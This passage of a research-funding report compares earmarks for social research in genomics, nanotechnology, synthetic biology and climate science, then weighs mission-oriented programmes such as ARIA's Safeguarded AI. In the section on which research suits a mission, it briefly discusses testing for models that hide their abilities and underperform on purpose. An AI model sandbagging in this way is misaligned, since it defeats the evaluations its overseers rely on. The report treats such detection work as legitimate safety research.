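| US nanotechnology initiative | No fixed share | Each agency separately | Research centres, trials in laboratories | Mislabelled projects, no targets |
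| SynBERC, synthetic biology | One strand of a research centre | The centre, led by an engineer | A new model of collaboration, which failed | Unequal power |
| Climate research, 37 countries | None reserved, about 10% in practice | Hundreds of funders | Not measured | Too little on how to cut emissions |

### The Human Genome Project

In the United States, the NIH and the Department of Energy funded the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced human DNA. In October 1988, at the press conference announcing his appointment to lead the NIH's part, James Watson unexpectedly said that some of the money should go to studying the ethical implications. The Institute of Medicine's *Biomedical Politics* (1991) includes an eyewitness account of what followed. An NIH advisory committee agreed on 3%. At a Senate hearing in November 1989, Al Gore asked whether the Department of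 Energy had made a similar promise and learned that it hadn't. He strongly suggested that it should and mentioned there would be more hearings. The department then reserved 3% as well.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH raised the share it reserved for research on ethical and social questions to 5% in 1991, and that Congress made "not less than 5 percent" a legal requirement two years later. The paper doesn't describe anyone working out how much research those questions needed. The field became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

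Even a small share of a huge project's budget was a lot of money for a field as small as bioethics. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij note in *Adapt or perish?* (2014) that the NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics. Some bioethicists worried that the money would draw colleagues away from other pressing problems in medicine.

The yearly ELSI budget grew from $1.57m in 1990 to about $23m in 2021. From 2018 to 2021 it stayed between 5.1% and 5.4% of the NIH genome institute's spending on outside research, so the legal minimum of 5% seems to have become the normal share. The minimum protected ELSI from cuts, but it also gave officials an obvious point at which to stop raising that share. It also tied the budget to spending on genomics rather than to the number of ethical problems.

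Some of this money helped answer practical questions. In 1991 the programme invited proposals on screening healthy people for the gene variants that cause cystic fibrosis in children who inherit them from both parents. It funded seven studies and had the researchers meet regularly to share results. Six years later, in 1997, their work informed an NIH conference, and two American medical colleges based guidelines on the conference's recommendations. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen call this the first direct use of ELSI research in clinical policy.

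ELSI researchers also questioned whether scientists should reuse stored tissue without asking the donors. In 1995 a group of them recommended that scientists obtain new consent or a formal waiver. Many scientists complained about the cost and delay, but many of today's consent procedures are based on those recommendations.

The best-known result is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information. Boyer and McEwen say that early ELSI studies of genetic discrimination laid a foundation for the law, and Dolan and colleagues list it among the programme's concrete outcomes. This is plausible, but the law came 18 years after the programme started, and politicians were worried about the issue before the research had produced much. According to the Institute of Medicine, Congressman David Obey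 was pressing the NIH in early 1990 about insurers and employers misusing genetic information. The research probably helped to shape and justify the law, but it wasn't what first drew politicians' attention to the issue.

The people who credit ELSI with the law have ties to the programme. Boyer and McEwen directed it, and Dolan and colleagues are partly based at a centre it funds.

### No route into policy

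The two agencies set up a working group to develop policy options as well as guide the research. But it was only an advisory body inside the agencies and had little influence on national policy. The grants programme couldn't make up for this, because it chose academic projects by peer review and had no authority to make policy.

The arrangement broke down in 1996. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The working group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned, complaining of interference in the group's budget and public positions. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to become independent. He also called the 95/5 division between sequencing and social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" An outside review that Collins had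 helped commission recommended giving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary, and by 1997 the working group no longer existed.

Dolan and colleagues leave open whether this was a way of silencing the group. Separating research from policy still worked fairly well in at least one case. ELSI research on gene patents informed a report by a committee advising the health secretary. The report became part of the evidence in the case against Myriad Genetics, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that companies can't patent naturally occurring DNA.

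Critics also thought ELSI had too little influence on the science. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* cites the philosopher Kitcher, who argued that ELSI concentrated on later social effects and did too little to steer the research itself.

There were exceptions. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first reference sequence would come from one person. Scientists on the project weren't very concerned, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI researchers pointed out that somebody might still identify the donor, which would also expose the donor's relatives. The agencies then recruited more donors and wrote new consent rules.

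The later HapMap Project, which compared genetic variation between populations, involved ELSI researchers from the start. By then the programme had been funding ELSI research for about a decade, so it had experienced people to call on. They helped choose and name the populations, and insisted on consulting the communities that would give samples. This slowed the work and frustrated some geneticists, but Boyer and McEwen think it also protected HapMap from the accusations of exploitation that had damaged an earlier project.

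The programme's independence remained a problem. Andrews reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had left on bad terms and may not be a neutral witness, but *Grand Challenges in Global Health* reports that *Science* also quoted Watson as saying of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked". The programme's first list of research topics left out an obvious ethical question, whether the genome project deserved so much public money, which was awkward to ask because the project's budget funded the programme.

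### Safety and social research in nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates American research on materials at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) explains that a 2003 law set up programmes and assigned responsibilities for environmental, health and safety concerns, among other things. The law didn't set aside a fixed percentage of funding for these concerns.

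This is the most useful of the four cases for a funder of AI research, because the initiative paid for rough equivalents of both fields. Its safety researchers studied, for example, whether tiny particles of silver are toxic, which makes their work similar to technical AI safety research. It also funded research on ethical, legal and social questions. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*, the initiative had spent nearly $650m on safety since 2005, and more than $350m on education and social research combined.

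The $350m includes education, which could be most of it, and the $650m includes projects that had little to do with safety, so the split between safety and social research was not necessarily 65/35. For 2006, agencies reported $37.7m of safety research, or 3% of all nanotechnology funding. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the figures and found that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect unrelated hazards. These projects accounted for about a fifth of the money, so the true share was nearer 2.3%.

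The GAO blamed the reporting categories and a lack of guidance on how to divide projects that covered several topics, rather than dishonesty. In *Nanotechnology* (2012), it found that the reported safety budget had reached $90m by 2010, about 5% of the total, but that for 18% of the projects reviewed it still wasn't clear that risk was the main subject. The auditors also asked for performance targets and an estimate of what the necessary research would cost. Four years later the initiative had produced neither, so nobody could tell whether 5% was too much or too little.

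### Social researchers in the laboratory

The money for social research paid for two university centres, at Arizona State and Santa Barbara. American funders also supported attempts to place social researchers inside laboratories, where they could discuss decisions with scientists before anyone had built a product.

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, first tried this in a nanoscale engineering laboratory by asking researchers about their choices as they made them, without trying to change them. According to *Nanotechnology and Society*, Fisher and Roop Mahajan's summary of the trial, the conversations added value and didn't hamper the research. One researcher changed several decisions as a result.

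Fisher then led a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). An annual report from CSPO, a science policy group at Arizona State, describes 20 coordinated laboratory studies. In each, a social researcher typically spent 12 weeks with the scientists. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, 20 such visits would cost about $460,000, which is cheap for a programme of this size.

The results are harder to judge. A later CSPO report mostly describes changes in how scientists understood their own role. According to the project's award record on Grantome, a database of research grants, laboratory staff often spoke well of the visits, and one wanted something similar in every PhD project. But scientists willing to host a social researcher were probably more sympathetic than most. Changes in laboratory attitudes also don't show that products became safer, which would have required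 following the products for years.

### The breakdown at SynBERC

SynBERC was an American research centre for synthetic biology, led from Berkeley by the engineer Jay Keasling. In 2006 its funder, the NSF, assigned the anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett to design a "post-ELSI" way for social researchers to work with biologists, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*.

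Their complaint about ELSI was much like Kitcher's. *Rabinow lab*, the team's page on OpenWetWare, a site for biologists, criticises ELSI for trying to predict how discoveries would affect society from outside and "downstream" of the scientific work. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that collaboration must go beyond observation and advice. They wanted anthropologists and biologists to define problems together from the start.

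The experiment had ended by 2011, and Rabinow and Bennett described it in a book, *Designing Human Practices*. Bundschuh writes in a review of the book that everyone took for granted that the social scientists would learn about the biologists' work, without expecting the biologists to learn about theirs. Rabinow and Bennett concluded that collaboration with power so unequal would almost certainly fail without fundamental changes.

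The NSF could require SynBERC to have social scientists but not make the engineers want their help. The engineers' success depended on making cells do useful things, and presumably very little on what the anthropologists thought. Rabinow and Bennett also asked for far more than Fisher did, whose project record on Grantome recommends regular, structured contact that doesn't tell scientists what to do. This is mostly one side's account of one centre, though, and the engineers might well say the anthropologists failed to offer anything useful.

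SynBERC also had a more conventional social research team. OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice* describes applied work on security, environmental risks and intellectual property under Kenneth Oye of MIT. Such work requires biologists to provide information but not to rethink their field. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, which draws on more than 48 researcher-years of work with synthetic biologists, advises collaborators to discuss the goals they don't share. A funder could ask applicants to do this before it awards a joint grant, so that they don't spend five years finding out that their goals differ.

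### Climate research without an earmark

*The misallocation of climate research funding* (Overland and Sovacool, 2020) reports that only 0.12% of research funding went to social science research on how to get societies to cut emissions. This is the most quoted figure on neglected social research.

"The Misallocation of Climate Research Funding" used a database of 4.3 million grants, worth $1.3tn, from 333 funders in 37 countries. It identified climate research by searching grant titles and summaries for key terms, using a list of 9 terms for a low estimate and a list of 89 for a high one. The database's software had already sorted the grants by discipline. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received about $40bn for climate research, while the social sciences and humanities received $4.6bn, or roughly 10% of the total.

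Much of that 10% went to subjects other than mitigation, such as coping with floods. So Overland, Sovacool and their assistants picked out the mitigation grants from a random sample of 1,500 social science grants. They included borderline cases, which worked against their own argument. From the sample, they estimated that the social science of mitigation received 5.21% of climate research funding.

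The 0.12% figure is a share of research funding across all fields. Climate research received 2.38% of that funding when measured with the short list of terms, and 5.21% of 2.38% is 0.12%. Quoting 0.12% as the share of climate funding therefore understates the share by a factor of more than 40.

The dollar figure also contains an error. Overland and Sovacool give the amount as $393m, but 0.12% of $1.3tn is about $1.6bn. The $393m may be the total for the sample alone. The percentages agree with one another, so they are probably safer to use.

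The data cover only competitive grants, which leaves out much of the research in countries such as China, France and Germany. The classification also counts urban planning as a technical field. Overland and Sovacool acknowledge that, as social scientists, they have an interest in more money for their field. But they also sharply criticise some social science, citing a finding that 29% of 4,444 energy studies had no research design.

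A later study by one of the same researchers suggests the neglect is less severe. *Science for whom?* (Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu, 2022) surveyed the leaders of 1,000 energy and climate projects about which disciplines they involved. The social sciences made up 27%, the arts and humanities 18%, and engineering and technology 28%, a more even spread than the researchers had expected. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 400,000 climate publications, which found that the social sciences were over-represented in the reports of the UN's climate panel.

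These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because a discipline can take part in many projects and still get little of the money. Sovacool and colleagues also warn that their sample isn't representative. They began with 114,201 possible projects but could include only those whose leaders they reached and who agreed to answer.

Nobody has shown what more money for social research would have achieved, and this is the bigger weakness in the argument for it. Overland and Sovacool infer from slow progress on emissions that research money is misallocated. But they also point out that social scientists have already proposed carbon taxes and other remedies. If governments ignore these remedies, funding more research may not help much, unless the research is about why governments ignore them.

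### Three ways to reserve money

A fixed earmark inside a technical programme, like ELSI's, tends to last. The NIH's share has survived for more than 30 years and several changes of government, and it has funded the training of successive generations of researchers, which took 18% of the ELSI budget in 2020. The Department of Energy's smaller share, which the 1993 legal minimum didn't cover, ended after the first genome sequence was complete. The weakness of this design is that the people who run the science also control the money for criticising it. A fixed percentage also encourages agencies to count whatever they can towards it.

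Placing social researchers inside technical projects gives them a chance to influence decisions while changes are still easy to make. This worked best where the scientists had a reason to listen, as in HapMap, where a quarrel with the communities giving samples could have ruined the project. It worked badly at SynBERC, where the scientists could carry on without the social researchers. An embedded researcher is also poorly placed to study how a product affects people years after it leaves the laboratory.

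An independent programme avoids the conflict of interest. Britain's social science council funded a network of centres on the social and economic effects of genomics from 2002 to 2012, as Dolan and colleagues record. The genome scientists didn't control its budget, so the network was free to ask whether genomics deserved its funding. But an independent body has no guaranteed access to laboratories, and it is easier to close. An American ethics committee that grew out of a bill Gore introduced in 1983 ended in 1989 without issuing a report. There is little evidence of what the British centres changed, so the case for independence rests mainly on what went wrong inside the genome project.

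A funder could embed social researchers in technical teams to study questions those teams want answered, such as how to test a chatbot on real users, and give independent grants for questions that might embarrass the teams. Under either arrangement, someone other than the researchers should be responsible for turning findings into policy, because this can take a long time when it is nobody's job, as happened with ELSI.

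### How far the cases apply to AI

Funders copy one another's percentages, so these cases don't show that 5%, or any other share, is the right one. A committee settled on 3% after Watson's surprise announcement, and Congress wrote 5% into law. Other countries chose similar shares. The Netherlands reserved 4% of a €189m genomics budget in 2001, or about €7.6m, and Norwegian programmes have set aside 2% to 5%. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* now proposes 5% for research on deliberately altering the climate, though with more independence than ELSI had.

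The percentages also come from a different kind of budget than the one AI safety funders are dividing. ELSI received 5% of the money for developing genomics, not of money for making genomics safe. The nearest AI equivalent would be 5% of a general AI programme such as UKRI's, or £79m over four years. A foundation with £100m for technical safety and sociotechnical research would be misreading the precedent if it cited ELSI as a reason to give sociotechnical research £5m.

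ELSI took six years to influence medical guidelines and 18 to help produce a law, which would be far too slow if AI keeps changing as fast as it has. But early ELSI researchers had to speculate about genetic tests that didn't exist yet, and colleagues criticised them for it. AI researchers can study products people already use, so useful findings might come sooner.

Public funders also have less power over AI than they had over genomics. The NIH could impose consent rules on the scientists it paid, but the leading AI companies don't depend on public grants. These companies could refuse to admit a social researcher, or admit one and ignore the advice, as SynBERC's engineers were able to do. Fisher's good results came from laboratories that were willing to take part, so they are weak evidence about what would happen in a company racing its competitors.

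The lesson from nanotechnology about labels is probably the one that applies best to AI, because AI grants are at least as hard to classify. If a funder reserved £20m for sociotechnical research and a fifth of it went to mislabelled projects, as in the 2006 nanotechnology figures, sociotechnical research would get only £16m. The funder would discover this only if someone outside the programme read each grant.

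## When do mission-oriented programmes work, and would they suit AI safety?

An earmark determines which field gets the money, but not who chooses the projects or who can stop them. In an open competition, researchers propose their own ideas, reviewers rank them, and the winners work largely undisturbed until the grant runs out. In a mission-oriented programme, the funder sets a goal, usually with a deadline. A manager then recruits teams to reach it, divides the work among them and can end projects that fall behind.

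The best-known model is DARPA, the American defence research agency, founded as ARPA in 1958. Fuchs (2019), in *ARPA*, contrasts it with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose biologists choose their own questions. DARPA's staff choose the mission and have a lot of power over how projects run. So the evidence in favour of Howard Hughes grants supports an approach close to the opposite of DARPA's.

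Other American agencies have copied the model. According to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*, the 2021 plan for a health version included a limited term for the director, to maintain urgency, and the freedom to start and stop projects at a moment's notice.

*Promises and Challenges of the "ARPA Model"* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the model suits mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". Technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near their limits, which makes an S on a graph. A nascent S-curve is still in the first slow stage. An innovation system is inefficient if good ideas go undeveloped, for instance because companies can't profit from them and grant panels find them too odd. In AI, these conditions would exclude most work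 on making chatbots more useful, since companies already spend heavily on it.

### Wars, moonshots and cancer

Some of the best statistical evidence on missions comes from the Second World War. Gross and Sampat, in *America, Jump-Started* (2023), studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid American companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and much else. They compared clusters, each a field of technology in one county, by the share of their wartime patents that the Office had supported. The more heavily supported clusters pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead at least into the 1970s.

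That is good evidence that a burst of directed research can have lasting effects. It's weaker evidence for missions over open grants, because the comparison is with places that got less wartime money, not with similar places that got the same sum to spend as they liked. Unlike most funders, the Office also had a customer, the armed forces, that knew roughly what it needed and used whatever worked straight away.

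Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) argue in *Public R&D and Social Challenges* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings are poor models for problems such as climate change, because in both projects the government set the specification, paid for the work and was the only user of the result. Cutting emissions depends on millions of households and firms choosing to buy cleaner technology, so its cost and convenience matter as much as whether it works.

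In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Nelson had asked more broadly why a country could land people on the moon but not fix the schools and poverty of its inner cities. He blamed partly conflicting interests and partly a lack of know-how, which research on social problems was slow to supply. NASA could test a rocket engine on a stand and learn why it failed, but a teaching method that works in one school may fail in the next for reasons nobody can isolate.

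Sarewitz and Nelson's *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008) turns this into three rules, all of which vaccines meet. The technology must embody most of the chain from cause to effect, people must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few dispute, and research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Whether the American war on cancer succeeded is disputed. The National Cancer Act of 1971 greatly increased research funding, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. Instead, the age-adjusted death rate rose until 1991. Bailar and Smith concluded in *Progress against Cancer?* (1986) that the country was losing, and wanted more emphasis on prevention. The rate has since fallen by about a third, partly because of better treatment and earlier detection, but also because fewer people smoke. Defenders can credit the mission with the biology behind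 newer drugs, but critics can reply that reducing smoking was never its main aim. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases, so no single discovery could complete the mission.

### Mazzucato and her critics

Mariana Mazzucato makes the best-known case for missions. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she argues that governments should set bold goals with measurable targets and deadlines, then let many different projects compete to reach them. Her book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) traces the internet, GPS and other technologies in the iPhone to public money, much of it military.

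One objection is that she selects successes. Tracing the iPhone's technologies back to their funding will turn up useful public programmes and miss those that contributed nothing. A fair test would start with every mission, including the forgotten ones, and estimate what the money would have achieved elsewhere. Critics in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection edited by Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, add that missions do not account for such opportunity costs, that officials lack the information to design them well, and that established interests can capture them.

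Mazzucato accepts that some public bets fail. She compares the American government's loan to Tesla with its loan guarantee for Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011, and argues that the public should have shared in Tesla's gains to cover such losses. This is a sensible point about who profits, but neither she nor the critics can show what would have happened without the missions. Neither side can say how often missions beat the alternatives, so a funder has to judge by whether its own problem has the features that seemed to matter in the past.

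### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, the £59m programme at Britain's research agency ARIA, is a good test of the mission-oriented model in technical safety research. Like DARPA, ARIA gives its programme directors wide discretion. Its chair writes in the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that directors need the freedom to expand successful work quickly and stop what isn't working.

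The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was dissatisfied with existing safety tests. He points out in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that testers can try only a finite number of questions, and that a user may ask a dangerous one they missed. He wanted a mathematical guarantee covering every situation a system could plausibly start from.

He proposed a "gatekeeper". On a power grid, for example, AI models would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. Other AI models would train a controller to run the grid and search for a proof that it met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof before anyone switched the controller on. Such a proof is hard to find but easy to check, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

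One specification in the thesis requires that the controller have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The guarantee holds only if the model of the grid is accurate, so Dalrymple also wanted teams of people to audit the model.

The programme was meant to end with a demonstration that AI could beat existing methods on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where its full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple favoured problems that scientists already understood and could measure, with an existing system to compare against. He also wanted unbiased data or a plan to deal with the bias, and warned that models of crime or social outcomes could hide bias. These conditions are close to Sarewitz and Nelson's and would exclude most sociotechnical questions.

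Dalrymple's larger, political ambition was for a successful demonstration to persuade the world's AI developers to use the most powerful systems only with such guarantees. In his simplified model, they might agree if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
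|---|---|---|
| Theory and software tools | Languages for models, specifications and proofs | Expanded, with £18m more |
| Machine learning | £18m (figure set later) for one institution | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and others | £20m call for cybersecurity |
| Sociotechnical research | A "gate" to approve or block deployment | Six teams, sharing up to £3.4m |

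### The sociotechnical strand

Dalrymple recognised in the thesis that a system could provably meet a specification that didn't account for the people the system affected. The thesis therefore included a "sociotechnical gate", a process in which different groups would discuss acceptable risks and decide whether each deployment, release or publication should go ahead.

In its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2024), ARIA offered a total of £3.4m to fund two to six teams of social scientists, lawyers and others for up to 18 months. It planned another £1m for a later round on Safeguarded AI's effects on society. The two sums make up 7% of the programme's £59m, slightly more than the 5% for social research on genomics.

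ARIA chose six teams. A group at Warwick is studying how to combine people's differing preferences about safety, and the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on public deliberation. Other projects cover AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, and the governance of AI laboratories. A team led from Birmingham is studying how to verify a system's safety without revealing private information, which is technical research if projects are classified by their main question. Without that project, the sociotechnical share may be somewhat below 7%, since an even split would give each team about £570,000.

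ARIA judged these projects by how well they could shape the way people design and deploy Safeguarded AI systems. It suggested, for example, that a team could write decision-making rules for the institution that would get the £18m, or test that institution's governance for weaknesses. This gave the social researchers a specific user for their work, which the early genomics programme often lacked, but they would have that user only if the rest of the mission went to plan.

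### How ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18m machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because new AI models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

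This was a judgement about additionality, and it looks right. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple, gives an example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI that had no special training in proving theorems to rewrite a widely used file-compression library and prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data. A conventional funder might have spent the £18m on abilities that companies were about to supply.

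The decision still had drawbacks. ARIA had already offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The social researchers, who were due to start in March 2025, also lost the institution whose rules they might have written. They kept their contracts, and other AI laboratories could adopt their work but are not required to.

ARIA then dropped the planned second round for applications such as power grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection if attackers can download a powerful model and run it without one.

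Nora Ammann became director in 2026, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. Ammann's new *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published that May, gives a second reason for the changes. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

The new cybersecurity work follows DARPA closely. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme built flight-control software with mathematical proofs of security, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. The obstacle to wider use was the labour required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call (2026) notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. ARIA hopes that AI will greatly reduce this labour.

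ARIA planned to fund three to six teams to build verified software and an independent team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers get one week, and the builders and ARIA choose the next target in the last week. This is an extreme form of releasing money in stages, and it gives the programme a much clearer test than "scientific consensus" could.

Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. The case for better cybersecurity doesn't depend on who created HACMS, and Dalrymple was interested in cybersecurity before Fisher took over. But when a few people can redirect a programme in one conversation, their backgrounds matter a great deal, and there is no review panel to balance them.

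Large companies could also benefit without applying for a grant. ARIA expects each building team to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. A team that started in September 2026 could complete about eight cycles by the end of November 2027. It might spend up to £1.6m of a £2.5m to £3.5m award on computing, much of it presumably bought from AI and cloud companies. ARIA also hopes that AI developers will train future models on its open-source tools. That could spread good methods, but it would also help make AI more capable. The 2024 plan had kept the machine-learning work secret partly because it could make misuse easier.

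### What the programme has achieved

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its published results are thin so far. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of its theory projects as closed but doesn't report what they found. In the work ARIA describes most fully, a team led from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for Safeguarded AI. This was useful groundwork, but ARIA then stopped prioritising that kind of application.

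ARIA had expected to notify the winners of the cybersecurity call by the end of July 2026, with work starting in September. In December ARIA still said on its website that it would announce them in the coming months. It had also expected to open a £1m round on social effects around late 2026, but the round wasn't among the programme's open calls in December.

Mission-oriented programmes are meant to stop weak projects, so it would be unfair to call this one a failure for abandoning its original approach. But ARIA has also changed the goal, from finding a safe way to use powerful AI to building software that withstands attackers who have it. ARIA could achieve the new goal without showing that the original one was possible, and an outsider would find it hard to say whether the £59m had been well spent.

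The change also affects how the money is divided. On a narrow definition, cyber defence is neither technical safety nor sociotechnical research, so up to a third of a budget that looked technical in 2024 may now belong in neither category, without anyone having to decide that technical safety deserved less. ARIA's other programme in the same area, Scaling Trust, is worth nearly £50m, and the first teams ARIA lists for it are all working on technology, such as secure communication between AI agents. The £4.4m for sociotechnical work is about 4% of the two programmes' combined funding.

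Even complete success in cybersecurity would leave much of the problem for others to solve. ARIA cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers. The remaining attacks depend heavily on how staff and organisations behave, which a proof about software can't change.

### Which research suits a mission?

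Neither technical AI safety nor sociotechnical AI research as a whole fits the mission-oriented model. A funder would do better to consider the goal, customer and end point of each research problem.

| Problem | Who would use the answer? | Is there a measurable finish? | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security proofs for critical software | Operators and software suppliers | Yes, a checked proof that survives attack | Mission |
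| Tests for models that underperform on purpose | Government institutes and AI companies | Partly | Small mission, plus open grants |
| How to align AI much more capable than people | AI developers | No agreed test | Open grants |
| Whether a chatbot makes users dependent | A regulator or developer | Yes, an effect measured by a set date | Mission, if a user has committed |
| AI's effects on jobs | Governments, firms, workers | No single finish | Open grants and long-term data |
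| Whether AI programmes serve the public | Parliaments, courts, citizens | No | Independent open grants |

Tests for deliberate underperformance are a borderline case for a mission-oriented programme. A manager could give several teams the same set of models, some of which researchers had secretly trained to hide their abilities, and drop the methods that failed to identify those models. But a method might catch these planted cases and miss a model that had learned to hide its abilities on its own. If the manager stopped every other approach too early, the programme would meet its target and leave the danger in place. Open grants for unfashionable methods reduce this risk at low cost.

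For alignment more generally, the lack of an agreed test is a stronger reason to avoid a mission. In an open competition, a safety benchmark that measures capability instead of safety misleads only the researchers who choose it, but a mission manager could impose it on every team. A manager might still help by bringing together people who wouldn't otherwise cooperate, as Safeguarded AI did with mathematicians and engineers. Dalrymple expected his theory teams to change problems every few months, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. This looser kind of mission, with no fixed endpoint, may suit early theory better than fixed milestones or isolated grants.

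Some sociotechnical research suits a mission-oriented programme because it has a clear customer and deadline. Suppose a regulator has to decide within 18 months whether to restrict companion chatbots. A programme manager could commission a measure of relationship-seeking behaviour, a randomised trial and a survey of heavy users, and make sure all three used the same definitions. But the manager shouldn't be able to stop the trial halfway because early results look dull, since the regulator would also need to know if there was no effect.

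Research on how AI affects jobs or courts is closer to the inner-city problems Nelson described. Nobody can order a whole labour market to adopt a remedy, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. A mission might build a shared dataset, since that task has a clear end, while separate grants let economists and sociologists use the data to study questions that no manager thought of. Those grants would have to continue when the director changes and, preferably, when the government does.

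Social researchers inside a mission also need some protection from its manager. In Safeguarded AI, they got an early say in what the technology was for, but lost their intended user eight months after they started. A funder could give such a team a second user from the start, such as a regulator, and guarantee its funding even if the technical work changes direction. Research on whether the mission is worth having belongs outside it, as it did with the genome project.

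## How fast can each field absorb new money?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend well in a given period. It is limited by whichever input runs out first, such as suitable recruits or supervisors. Suppose a foundation pays for 80 new researchers in a field with only ten supervisors, who can each take on four. Half of the new researchers will have no proper supervision. If the field can't find 80 suitable recruits, much of the money will go on higher pay for people who already work in it.

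### Which input runs out first?

| Input | Technical safety research | Sociotechnical research |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Many applicants, fewer with experience | Many social scientists, most on other topics |
| Supervisors | Probably the scarcest input | Plentiful in universities, if they change topic |
| Computing | Costly, but money buys it quickly | A small need in most studies |
| Models and data | Companies control the leading models | Companies, courts and employers control the records |
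| Participants | Only for uplift trials and similar work | Slow and expensive to recruit |
| Ethics review | Rarely needed | A delay, but seldom the main obstacle |

The evidence on supervisors is old and informal. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, mariushobbhahn (2023), a founder of Apollo Research, guessed that two to 20 times as many people could contribute to AI safety as organisations had places for. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the upper one adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. The post calls mentorship a huge bottleneck, partly because many potential mentors work at big AI companies and do little mentoring. It proposes letting fairly junior people lead small groups and learn from their mistakes. The author admits to having no solid method, and had just started an organisation of the kind the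 post recommends.

The post also assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. That figure must be out of date, given how many safety papers now appear each year. Nobody seems to publish a comparable count for sociotechnical research, whose researchers mostly work in departments such as economics, law and psychology.

Many people still want to enter the field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for its latest fellowship in AI safety policy, which is sociotechnical work under the main-question rule. The number of applicants is a measure of interest and doesn't show how many of them could do the work. People can also apply to several programmes at once, and AI has made applications quick to write.

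In Bo and colleagues' survey, time was the main obstacle to studies of people, and ethics approval mattered much less. Funders can free up some of that time by paying for research staff or for someone to take over a lecturer's teaching, but they can't buy court records or chat logs from an owner who refuses to share them. So surveys and analyses of existing data could probably grow quickly, while field studies depend on access that takes months or years to negotiate.

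### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

Universities already employ many economists and psychologists who could study AI, so how much new money sociotechnical research can absorb depends heavily on how many of them would switch. The best evidence on switching comes from medicine. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) examines calls for proposals in which the NIH sets aside about $2m to $3m for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

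Myers combined data on the money in each call, how closely each scientist's earlier work resembled the topic, and who applied. Scientists whose work is further from the topic have to change their research more to compete for the same money. Myers compared how strongly money and distance from the topic affected the decision to apply, and so could estimate how much extra money would make up for a given distance.

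To change their research by 30%, a common size of change in the data, scientists would need to expect roughly $4m, more than the NIH gives in any of its common grants. The expected amount is the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $20m call could attract only about five such applicants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces an abstract of Myers's draft that gives the result in different terms. A change of one standard deviation, which the abstract describes as small, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1m a year.

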